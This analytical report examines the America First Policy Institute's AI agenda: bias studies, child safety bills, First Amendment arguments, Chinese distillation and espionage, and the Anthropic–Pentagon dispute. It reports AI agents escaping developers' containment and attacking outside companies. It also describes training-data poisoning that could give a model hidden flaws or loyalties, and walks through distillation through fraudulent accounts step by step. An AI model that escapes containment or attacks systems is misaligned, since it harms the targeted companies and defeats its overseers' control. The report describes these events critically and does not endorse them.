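AFPI challenged technology companies over political bias before it worked on AI. On 7 July 2021 Trump sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, which had suspended him from their platforms after the attack on the Capitol that January. Rollins and McMahon appeared with him at the announcement. AFPI supported the suits through its litigation programme but was not a plaintiff.

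The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so Trump's lawyers argued that Democratic officials had pressured the platforms into acting for the state. A federal judge dismissed the Twitter case in May 2022, and no court accepted the theory in the other two cases. The companies settled after Trump won the 2024 election: Meta for $25 million in January 2025, X (formerly Twitter) for about $10 million in February, and YouTube for $24.5 million in September. The settlements set no legal precedent against the platforms.

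AFPI's transparency paper presents AI as the next stage of the same problem. It says technology companies "deplatformed" Trump and suppressed a story about Hunter Biden's laptop, and that AI would let them control information more broadly. The paper opens with the example of Google's Gemini image generator, which in February 2024 drew the Founding Fathers as black women and produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Google apologised and replaced the model. AFPI argues that people noticed only because the errors were crude, and that similar choices are harder to spot in answers about politics.

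### The evidence on political bias

Much of AFPI's evidence comes from David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand. His *Danger in the Machine*, published by the conservative Manhattan Institute in 2023, reports that 14 of the 15 political orientation tests he gave ChatGPT placed it on the left. He also found that OpenAI's content filter was more likely to flag hostile remarks about some groups than the same remarks about others. A later study of his seems to be the source of AFPI's statistic that 23 of 24 models leaned left across 11 tests. The exception was a model deliberately tuned to lean right.

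These tests make a model choose between set answers, which people seldom ask it to do in ordinary conversation. Partly to address this weakness, Rozado's 2025 study for the Manhattan Institute combined the tests with three other measures: whether models' wording resembled that of Republican or Democratic members of Congress, which way their policy proposals leaned, and how warmly they wrote about politicians from each side. Most chatbots still came out left of centre.

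AFPI also cites *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and used the answers to give each outcome a score, or utility. Larger models chose more consistently, and their political preferences tended to cluster on the left. AFPI's claim that one system valued Nigerian lives about 20 times as much as American ones appears to come from this study.

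That ratio is sensitive to small differences in preference. The researchers modelled the utility of saving N people from a given country as a × ln N + b, where a measures how much the number of people saved affects utility and b measures how much the model favours the country. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between their lives is e raised to the power of (the difference in b) ÷ a. If the difference is 0.3 and a is 0.1, the rate is e³, or about 20. A slight preference between countries can therefore produce a large ratio when the number of people saved has little effect on utility. The result is evidence of a troubling inconsistency, but it does not mean that the model would let twenty Americans die to save one Nigerian.

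Some of AFPI's other examples are weaker still. A Google model generated false criminal allegations against Senator Marsha Blackburn, but models also generate false claims about people with no political role, and AFPI does not show that this happens more often to conservatives. It reports that right-leaning outlets get less than 1% of AI-generated news citations, but does not say what share a neutral system would give them. It offers one exchange on X as evidence that executives bias models on purpose. The investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI steer its model towards "better policies", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". Altman's reply looks like a joke, and AFPI does not show that OpenAI acted on the suggestion.

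In Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics*, Burtell described the pattern as a centre-left lean "across the spectrum". He added that because AI is also persuasive, this lean may influence people's views. The lean is well supported and the influence is plausible, but a model that gives left-leaning answers on a quiz will not necessarily write in favour of them when someone asks for help with an essay.

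Newer studies have tested models under conditions closer to normal use. In May 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. Because the raters came from both parties, the study supports AFPI's general claim better than the quizzes do.

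AI companies' own tests from late 2025 were more favourable. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed political bias. Anthropic gave models paired requests from the left and the right and checked whether they helped equally with both. Most leading models scored between 89% and 97%, but Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Both companies were grading their own products, and they chose the definitions of bias. All of these results predate the models of late 2026.

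### Government tests for ideology

AFPI wants the government to evaluate AI for false and deceptive behaviour, "including woke ideology and CCP [Chinese Communist Party] propaganda", and to use the results when it buys AI systems. Trump had already ordered agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. In Truthout's *Trump’s Federal Guidelines for AI May Turbocharge Climate Denial and Racist Bias*, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union warned that the order might "undercut efforts to eliminate bias".

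A broader objection is that such tests themselves put political pressure on speech. The free-speech group FIRE points to officials' threats against AI companies after chatbots ranked Trump poorly on antisemitism. No lawsuit followed, but FIRE argues the threat alone put considerable pressure on a company to change its chatbot's answers. Trump's 2021 lawsuits made a similar complaint, accusing officials of using private companies to control speech.

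AFPI replies that the government should not dictate "where AI companies set the ideological dial", but that the public should know where it is set. This is a good defence of disclosure rules but a poor one of AFPI's own evaluations, because a government that tests for "woke ideology" and buys accordingly rewards one political leaning. The government may choose what it buys, and agencies need accurate tools, but AFPI would have a stronger case if it tested for partisan slant in either direction.

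Disclosure also has legal problems. In slides for Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) noted that courts often strike down laws that compel subjective or editorial disclosures. AFPI wants companies to publish the "subjective judgments" in their models, which is close to the kind of disclosure Coleman describes.

### Child safety proposals

In its Agenda, AFPI proposes four protections for minors:

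- age checks by app stores and chatbot providers
- a duty to detect dangerous conversations and report them to parents and the government
- a ban on chatbots discussing self-harm, suicide or sexual content with minors
- a ban on AI-generated sexual images of minors

AFPI's evidence of harm is stronger than its evidence of deliberate political bias. Campaigners who tested Character.AI, a chatbot app, with children's accounts logged 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours and classed 296 of them as grooming. A leaked Meta document allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children until journalists asked about it. In a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, lawyers found that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without further action. These cases show serious failures, but they don't show how common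 such failures are among the millions of children who use chatbots.

The Raine case is also AFPI's best argument for reporting duties, since a warning to his parents might have helped. But a child may tell a chatbot that a parent is abusing them, and AFPI does not explain how a company would avoid alerting that parent. A complete ban on discussing suicide could also stop a chatbot from telling a child where to get help, unless lawmakers wrote an exception.

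AFPI's most detailed proposal is a model bill, the *App Store Accountability Act* (2026). App stores with more than five million US users would have to verify every account holder's age group. A minor's account would need to be linked to a parent's, and the parent would have to approve each download and purchase. Stores would share the age group with app developers. Developers could not enforce a contract against a minor without parental consent. Federal and state officials could sue violators.

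The idea predates AFPI's bill. Senator Mike Lee and Representative John James introduced a federal bill in 2025, based on a model from the Digital Childhood Alliance, according to Daily Citizen's *Proposed ‘App Store Accountability’ Act Would Force Apps and App Stores*. Utah had also passed its own law by then. AFPI's bill uses the term "significant change" for app updates that require new consent. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 Age Assurance Report* traces that term to Utah.

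The bill has gaps. Children can reach many chatbots through a web browser without downloading an app. The bill also has no preemption clause, so it would not clearly replace the differing state versions, even though AFPI complains about a patchwork of state laws. One provision protects developers from liability if they comply with section 4, which covers app stores' duties. AFPI probably meant section 5, which covers developers' duties.

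A more basic objection is privacy, since stores might have to collect identity documents or face scans from hundreds of millions of people, according to Reason Foundation's *The App Store Accountability Act would undermine privacy and parental choice*. AFPI's bill limits what stores may collect, requires encryption, and lets developers see only a user's age group and consent status. These safeguards reduce the risk of misuse, but adults would still have to prove their age to use an app store.

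### Thayer's First Amendment defence

Thayer (2026) makes AFPI's legal case for regulating chatbots in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*. He also has a stake in the App Store Accountability Act, because his organisation helped design its legal framework, as he disclosed in *The Case for App Stores to Age Gate Harmful Online Products*.

Thayer relies mainly on Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, a 2025 case in which the Supreme Court upheld age checks on pornography sites in Texas. He reads the ruling as letting states use ordinary means, such as ID checks, wherever they already have power to regulate. He also argues that chatbots have weaker speech rights than social media because they mostly respond to one user's prompts. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit over a 14-year-old's suicide, a federal judge said she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

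From this he derives four rules that he thinks courts would accept: users must have accounts, companies must verify ages, children's accounts must be linked to a parent's, and companies must publish facts about child safety. He compares the account rule to the old legal duty to fence a swimming pool that might attract children. He bases the disclosure rule on Zauderer, a 1985 case that allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information from businesses. Figures on how many minors use a chatbot, or how often they mention suicide, would meet that standard.

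His advice conflicts with two of AFPI's other proposals. He tells legislators to avoid content-based restrictions, but AFPI would ban specified subjects in conversations with minors. He also warns that courts could apply their strictest review to laws that force companies to state political conclusions, and AFPI's plan to make companies publish their models' values runs that risk.

Critics on the right and left of the technology debate reject Thayer's premises. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Lyons argues that the Constitution protects many chatbot outputs and that the Garcia judge only postponed the question. The case then settled, as TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also notes, so it offers Thayer little support. Techdirt's *Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots* adds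 that minors have their own right to receive information. FIRE argues that writing a prompt is itself protected expression, whether or not the reply is protected.

Paxton is also a limited precedent because it concerned material that states may already keep from children, and Thayer accepts that most AI applications do not mainly distribute such material. In Texas, Judge Robert Pitman blocked an app store law, comparing it to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door, according to Trusted Future's *App Store Based Age Verification Policy Proposal*. The case was before a federal appeals court in June 2026, as the Washington Examiner's *This Republican bill could crush activism for young conservatives* reported.

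Thayer's defence is least convincing on anonymity. He argues that users need not fear retaliation or social judgement when they are talking only to a robot. But companies store these conversations, and lawyers obtained Adam Raine's. Under AFPI's own Agenda, companies would also report some conversations to the government, linked to a verified account.

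## Competition with China and the security of frontier AI

AFPI opposes many state AI laws partly because it thinks they could help China catch up. Mahmood (2026) gives the fullest account of that race in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, his testimony to the House committee on China on 16 April. Citing the research group Epoch AI, he put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. In his view, China lacks the capital, talent and chips to catch up fairly, so its companies copy what American models produce and its spies steal the technology behind them. He warned that China could also sabotage American models.

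### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. It has legitimate uses, and American companies permit some of them. The kind Mahmood described has four steps:

1. A developer opens many accounts with an American AI company under false identities.
2. It sends the American model huge numbers of questions and saves the answers.
3. It filters the answers. OpenAI says some developers now use its models for this too, and to imitate the feedback that human raters would give.
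4. It trains its own model to produce similar answers.

The copier gets a model that imitates some of the original model's abilities without obtaining its weights, and avoids much of the cost of developing those abilities.

Mahmood took his main figures from Anthropic, which reported in February 2026 that Chinese developers had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. Mahmood estimated that DeepSeek had earlier used only a few accounts and a few thousand samples for R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in early 2025.

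Google, OpenAI and xAI have made similar accusations, so there is little doubt that distillation happens. But these companies compete with the Chinese developers, and the figures are their own. Mahmood's observation that V3, the model underlying R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT is weak evidence of distillation. A model could pick up that habit from the large amount of ChatGPT-written text on the web, without anyone querying OpenAI's systems. Mahmood also called distillation illegal, but the specific rules he said it broke were the companies' terms of service.

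### Does a steady lag point to copying?

Top Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones for years. Mahmood argued that independent innovation would be "highly unlikely" to produce such a consistent pattern, while distillation would do so naturally. A copier can't start until the original is available, so it always trails by however long copying takes. He said only that distillation "may explain" the lag, but an AFPI issue brief published the same day said without qualification that theft, subversion and sabotage had kept Chinese developers from "falling irrecoverably behind".

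Mahmood's own dates count against the inference. The seven-month gap is an average since 2023, but by his account distillation grew from a few thousand samples for R1 to millions of exchanges a year later. If distillation set the size of the gap, the gap should have shrunk. AFPI could reply that it would otherwise have widened, because American companies have so many more chips. That may be true, but then copying alone doesn't explain the steady lag, which also depends on two opposing trends happening to balance.

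A shortage of chips can produce a steady lag without any copying. Suppose a model's ability depends only on the computing power used to train it, this power grows by a factor of g each year in both countries, and American developers always have k times as much as Chinese developers. China then trails by a constant (ln k) ÷ (ln g) years. In its Agenda, AFPI cites an estimate that g is between four and five. If g is 4.5, an American advantage of 2.4 times is enough to produce a lag of seven months.

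The same formula supports a better argument than the one AFPI made. Mahmood cited an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own a fifth of the AI computing power that Google owns alone. If training runs differed by a factor of five, the lag would be about 13 months. Something, such as copying or more efficient training, may therefore be helping Chinese developers do better than their chips would suggest. But total computing power is a poor measure of how much a company uses to train its best model, so the difference between seven months and 13 is weak evidence of this.

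A company that simply reads American researchers' papers and rebuilds American products will also trail by some months, year after year, without breaking any rule. Researchers also change jobs, and competitors can see from every new product which approach worked.

Mahmood conceded that it is "hard to estimate" how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI. He asked Congress to request a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgement by the US intelligence agencies, on what drives China's progress. The request is sensible but hard to reconcile with his claim that Chinese AI development is "largely founded on" distillation.

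### Theft and sabotage

Mahmood's best evidence of theft is the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury found him guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had taken more than two thousand pages, including details of how Google runs its AI data centres. Stolen model weights would be more dangerous, because a thief still has to work out how to use secrets like these but could run a stolen model immediately, without paying to train it.

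The evidence that China has stolen weights is much weaker. Mahmood cited a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI in writing that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal them, but he gave no confirmed case. He also noted that about 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in China, and that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services. These facts show how China could pressure researchers, but not how many have given in. The same researchers contribute to the American lead in talent that Mahmood described, so driving them out could help China.

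He did not propose visa limits. Humans First, a different conservative group, proposed them in October 2026, along with export controls (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). The group's platform, "America First AI Policy", is easy to confuse with AFPI's Agenda.

Mahmood's warning about sabotage was mostly about the future. Someone who tampers with a model's training data can give it a hidden flaw or loyalty that ordinary testing may miss, and a model with such a flaw could do great damage in a military system. Mahmood cited no case of China doing this to an American model, but he told Congress that "the available evidence suggests that they will succeed" unless someone stops them. The research he cited shows that such an attack could work, which is a good reason to take precautions but is far from enough to support that prediction.

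### Selling chips and banning the machines that make them

AFPI wants the world to buy the American AI "stack", meaning chips, data centres, models and applications. Trump had ordered officials in July 2025 to promote such exports. To protect this market, AFPI's Agenda proposed a global ban on selling China key chipmaking equipment, including the machines used to make advanced logic and memory chips, and those machines' subsystems. The ban would have to be global because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important machines.

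The Agenda contains no comparable ban on selling China finished AI chips. In December 2025, two weeks after AFPI published the Agenda, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The two policies can fit together, on the view that Chinese companies that can buy American chips will stay dependent on them as long as China can't build its own. But Mahmood counts the shortage of chips among China's main weaknesses, and each shipment eases that shortage. None of his seven recommendations to Congress would restrict chip sales.

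AFPI came closer to addressing the sale of AI chips to China in September 2026. In *Europe’s digital agenda is a gift to China*, Caro (2026) wrote, "Powerful AI chips are moving into China again," and urged the United States and Europe to keep the gap between American and Chinese AI companies open. But he directed his criticism at the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law that he accused of weakening American companies. Washington decides whether to allow the chip sales, which probably affect the gap more directly than European competition law does.

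AFPI also supports Trump's diplomacy with Beijing. In May 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed joint AI guardrails for biological, nuclear, cyber and other risks. AFPI then published a commentary suggesting that Trump's AI leadership might win him the Nobel Peace Prize.

### What AFPI wants the government to do

Mahmood's central proposal was for Congress to expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. By his count, it had received $30 million since 2023 and had 20 to 30 full-time staff. Two government documents alone had given it at least 21 tasks, and Britain had committed 11 times as much money to its equivalent. He suggested $50–100 million a year. The expanded office would give agencies technical help, connect them with industry, study the most advanced models and write technical standards. CAISI began as the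 AI Safety Institute under Biden, whose administration AFPI blames for holding AI back.

Mahmood's proposal on security standards was a bigger change for AFPI. In the Agenda, AFPI had wanted voluntary guidance on protecting models, with an advantage in government purchasing for companies that followed it. Five months later, he suggested that Congress let the Pentagon impose minimum standards on all large American AI developers. The 2026 defence authorisation act had required the Pentagon to draw up a security framework, but it set no deadline and covered only the Pentagon's own suppliers. Mahmood wanted standards within months, possibly with a duty to report attempted break-ins by foreign states.

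Mahmood had a good reason to make the rules compulsory. A company bears the full cost of guarding its model weights but only part of the damage if China steals them, so it will tend to spend too little on security. But compulsory rules could burden smaller developers more, and AFPI wants to help those developers. Mahmood didn't say how big a developer must be to count as "large".

Mahmood made several smaller suggestions:

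- Employees who report security weaknesses at AI companies would get legal protection from retaliation.
- An anti-distillation task force, coordinated by the National Security Agency (NSA), would share warnings and good practice with industry.
- The NSA would also lead voluntary exercises in which experts try to break into AI companies.
- Congress would formally authorise the State Department's new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which studies how adversaries might use AI.

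Mahmood says that non-disclosure agreements keep researchers from telling officials what they know, so the whistleblower proposal would help address the lack of evidence about theft.

The Agenda contains AFPI's proposals on biological weapons. Laboratories can order custom DNA from specialist companies, and AI could make it easier to design something dangerous. AFPI would let agencies require these companies to screen orders for sequences that could make a pathogen more harmful. It would also set security rules for benchtop DNA printers, which let laboratories make DNA without placing an order. Researchers with federal grants would have to buy from suppliers that follow established safety rules. Biden ordered a very similar purchasing condition in Executive Order 14110, but AFPI credits Trump's 2025 order on biological research.

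### From the June order to "existing authorities"

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He told officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, which the NSA's director would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump stated that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Council on Foreign Relations), Ferren and Nguyen nevertheless called the order a shift towards federal oversight.

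AFPI praised the executive order the same day. Mahmood (2026), in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, welcomed testing that was "voluntary and timely" and said the offices involved now had to build the expertise for it. The order included only part of what he had asked for in April. Trump listed protecting American intellectual property among its aims, but none of his instructions dealt with distillation, whistleblowers or security standards for AI companies. The order also doesn't name CAISI, whose parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, got only a consulting role, while the NSA got the central one.

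AI agents then caused a series of security incidents. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic checked its models and found three incidents. AFPI had already argued in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* that security worries were slowing the government's use of agents. On 11 September it published a report on how to prevent such attacks. By AFPI's count, experimental agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke out of their developers' containment and attacked at least ten companies between April and August.

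The next day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that caution would be worthwhile. Trump rejected their warnings on 14 September. In a post quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he dismissed the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity as a "HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026).

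Faulkender issued AFPI's statement the following day. He accepted that AI posed "legitimate national-security risks" but wanted the government to deal with them "through existing authorities". Existing powers cover only some of what Mahmood had proposed five months earlier:

| Proposal in April 2026 | Could officials do it without a new law? |
|---|---|
| Security standards for all large developers | Only in part, since the 2026 defence act covers Pentagon suppliers |
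| Protection for security whistleblowers | Probably not for most private employees |
| $50–100 million a year for CAISI | No, Congress must approve the money |
| Authorisation of the Bureau of Emerging Threats | No, though the bureau already operates |
| Anti-distillation task force | Largely, if companies take part voluntarily |
| NSA security exercises | Largely, because they would be voluntary |
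| National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese AI | Yes |

Faulkender may have meant only that officials should use the powers they have while Congress considers new ones, which is compatible with Mahmood's position. If he meant that existing powers are enough, he contradicted Mahmood on the most important proposals. Faulkender's phrase is close to what Trump had written a day earlier, which favours the second reading. But he did not repeat Trump's dismissal of AI's dangers, which would have been difficult four days after AFPI's report on the cyberattacks.

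### The Anthropic dispute

AFPI has sided with the government in its biggest fight with an AI company. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted no such limits, and in March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first action against Anthropic, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, according to the legal site Lawfare.

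The federal appeals court in Washington declined on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). AFPI filed a brief supporting the government on 23 April. Its chief legal officer argued in a news release that a company that sells itself as essential to national defence cannot then decide when the country may use its technology (O'Neill, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, 2026). The Taxpayers Protection Alliance announced a brief on the other side in *Watchdog Group Files Amicus Brief Blasting Illegal Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026).

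Anthropic won in California on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair process. She doubted that officials feared sabotage, since they had kept negotiating with Anthropic and wanted to use its newest model. In a passage quoted by the law firm Jones Walker, she wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary by "stubbornly insist[ing] on particular contracting terms". She set aside both the designation under one of the two laws and an order forbidding defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

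AFPI objected to the ruling the next day. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that courts may review national security decisions, but argued that a supplier can create a risk without meaning harm, just by keeping the power to withhold or alter a system the military depends on. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk.

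Thayer has a point about dependence. If a contractor builds Claude into a weapon, the Pentagon inherits Anthropic's conditions even if it never bought anything directly from Anthropic. That justifies refusing to buy the product or keeping it out of certain systems, but not banning contractors from all dealings with the company, including those unrelated to defence.

AFPI's stance also fits poorly with some of its other work. The Agenda warned that America must not "become China" by letting AI enable mass surveillance, one of the two uses Anthropic refused. AFPI can answer that laws, not companies, should set the limit, but that works only if the laws are strict enough. A week before filing its brief, AFPI had also relied on Anthropic's reports for its main figures on Chinese distillation. Anthropic may be less willing to share such information with a government that treats it as a threat.

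The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September. In April, it had refused Anthropic's request for a pause. As O'Neill noted, the judges weighed the harm to each side and found that the balance favoured the government, in a dispute over AI technology "during an active military conflict". AFPI filed its brief two weeks after the April ruling, so the brief cannot have influenced it.
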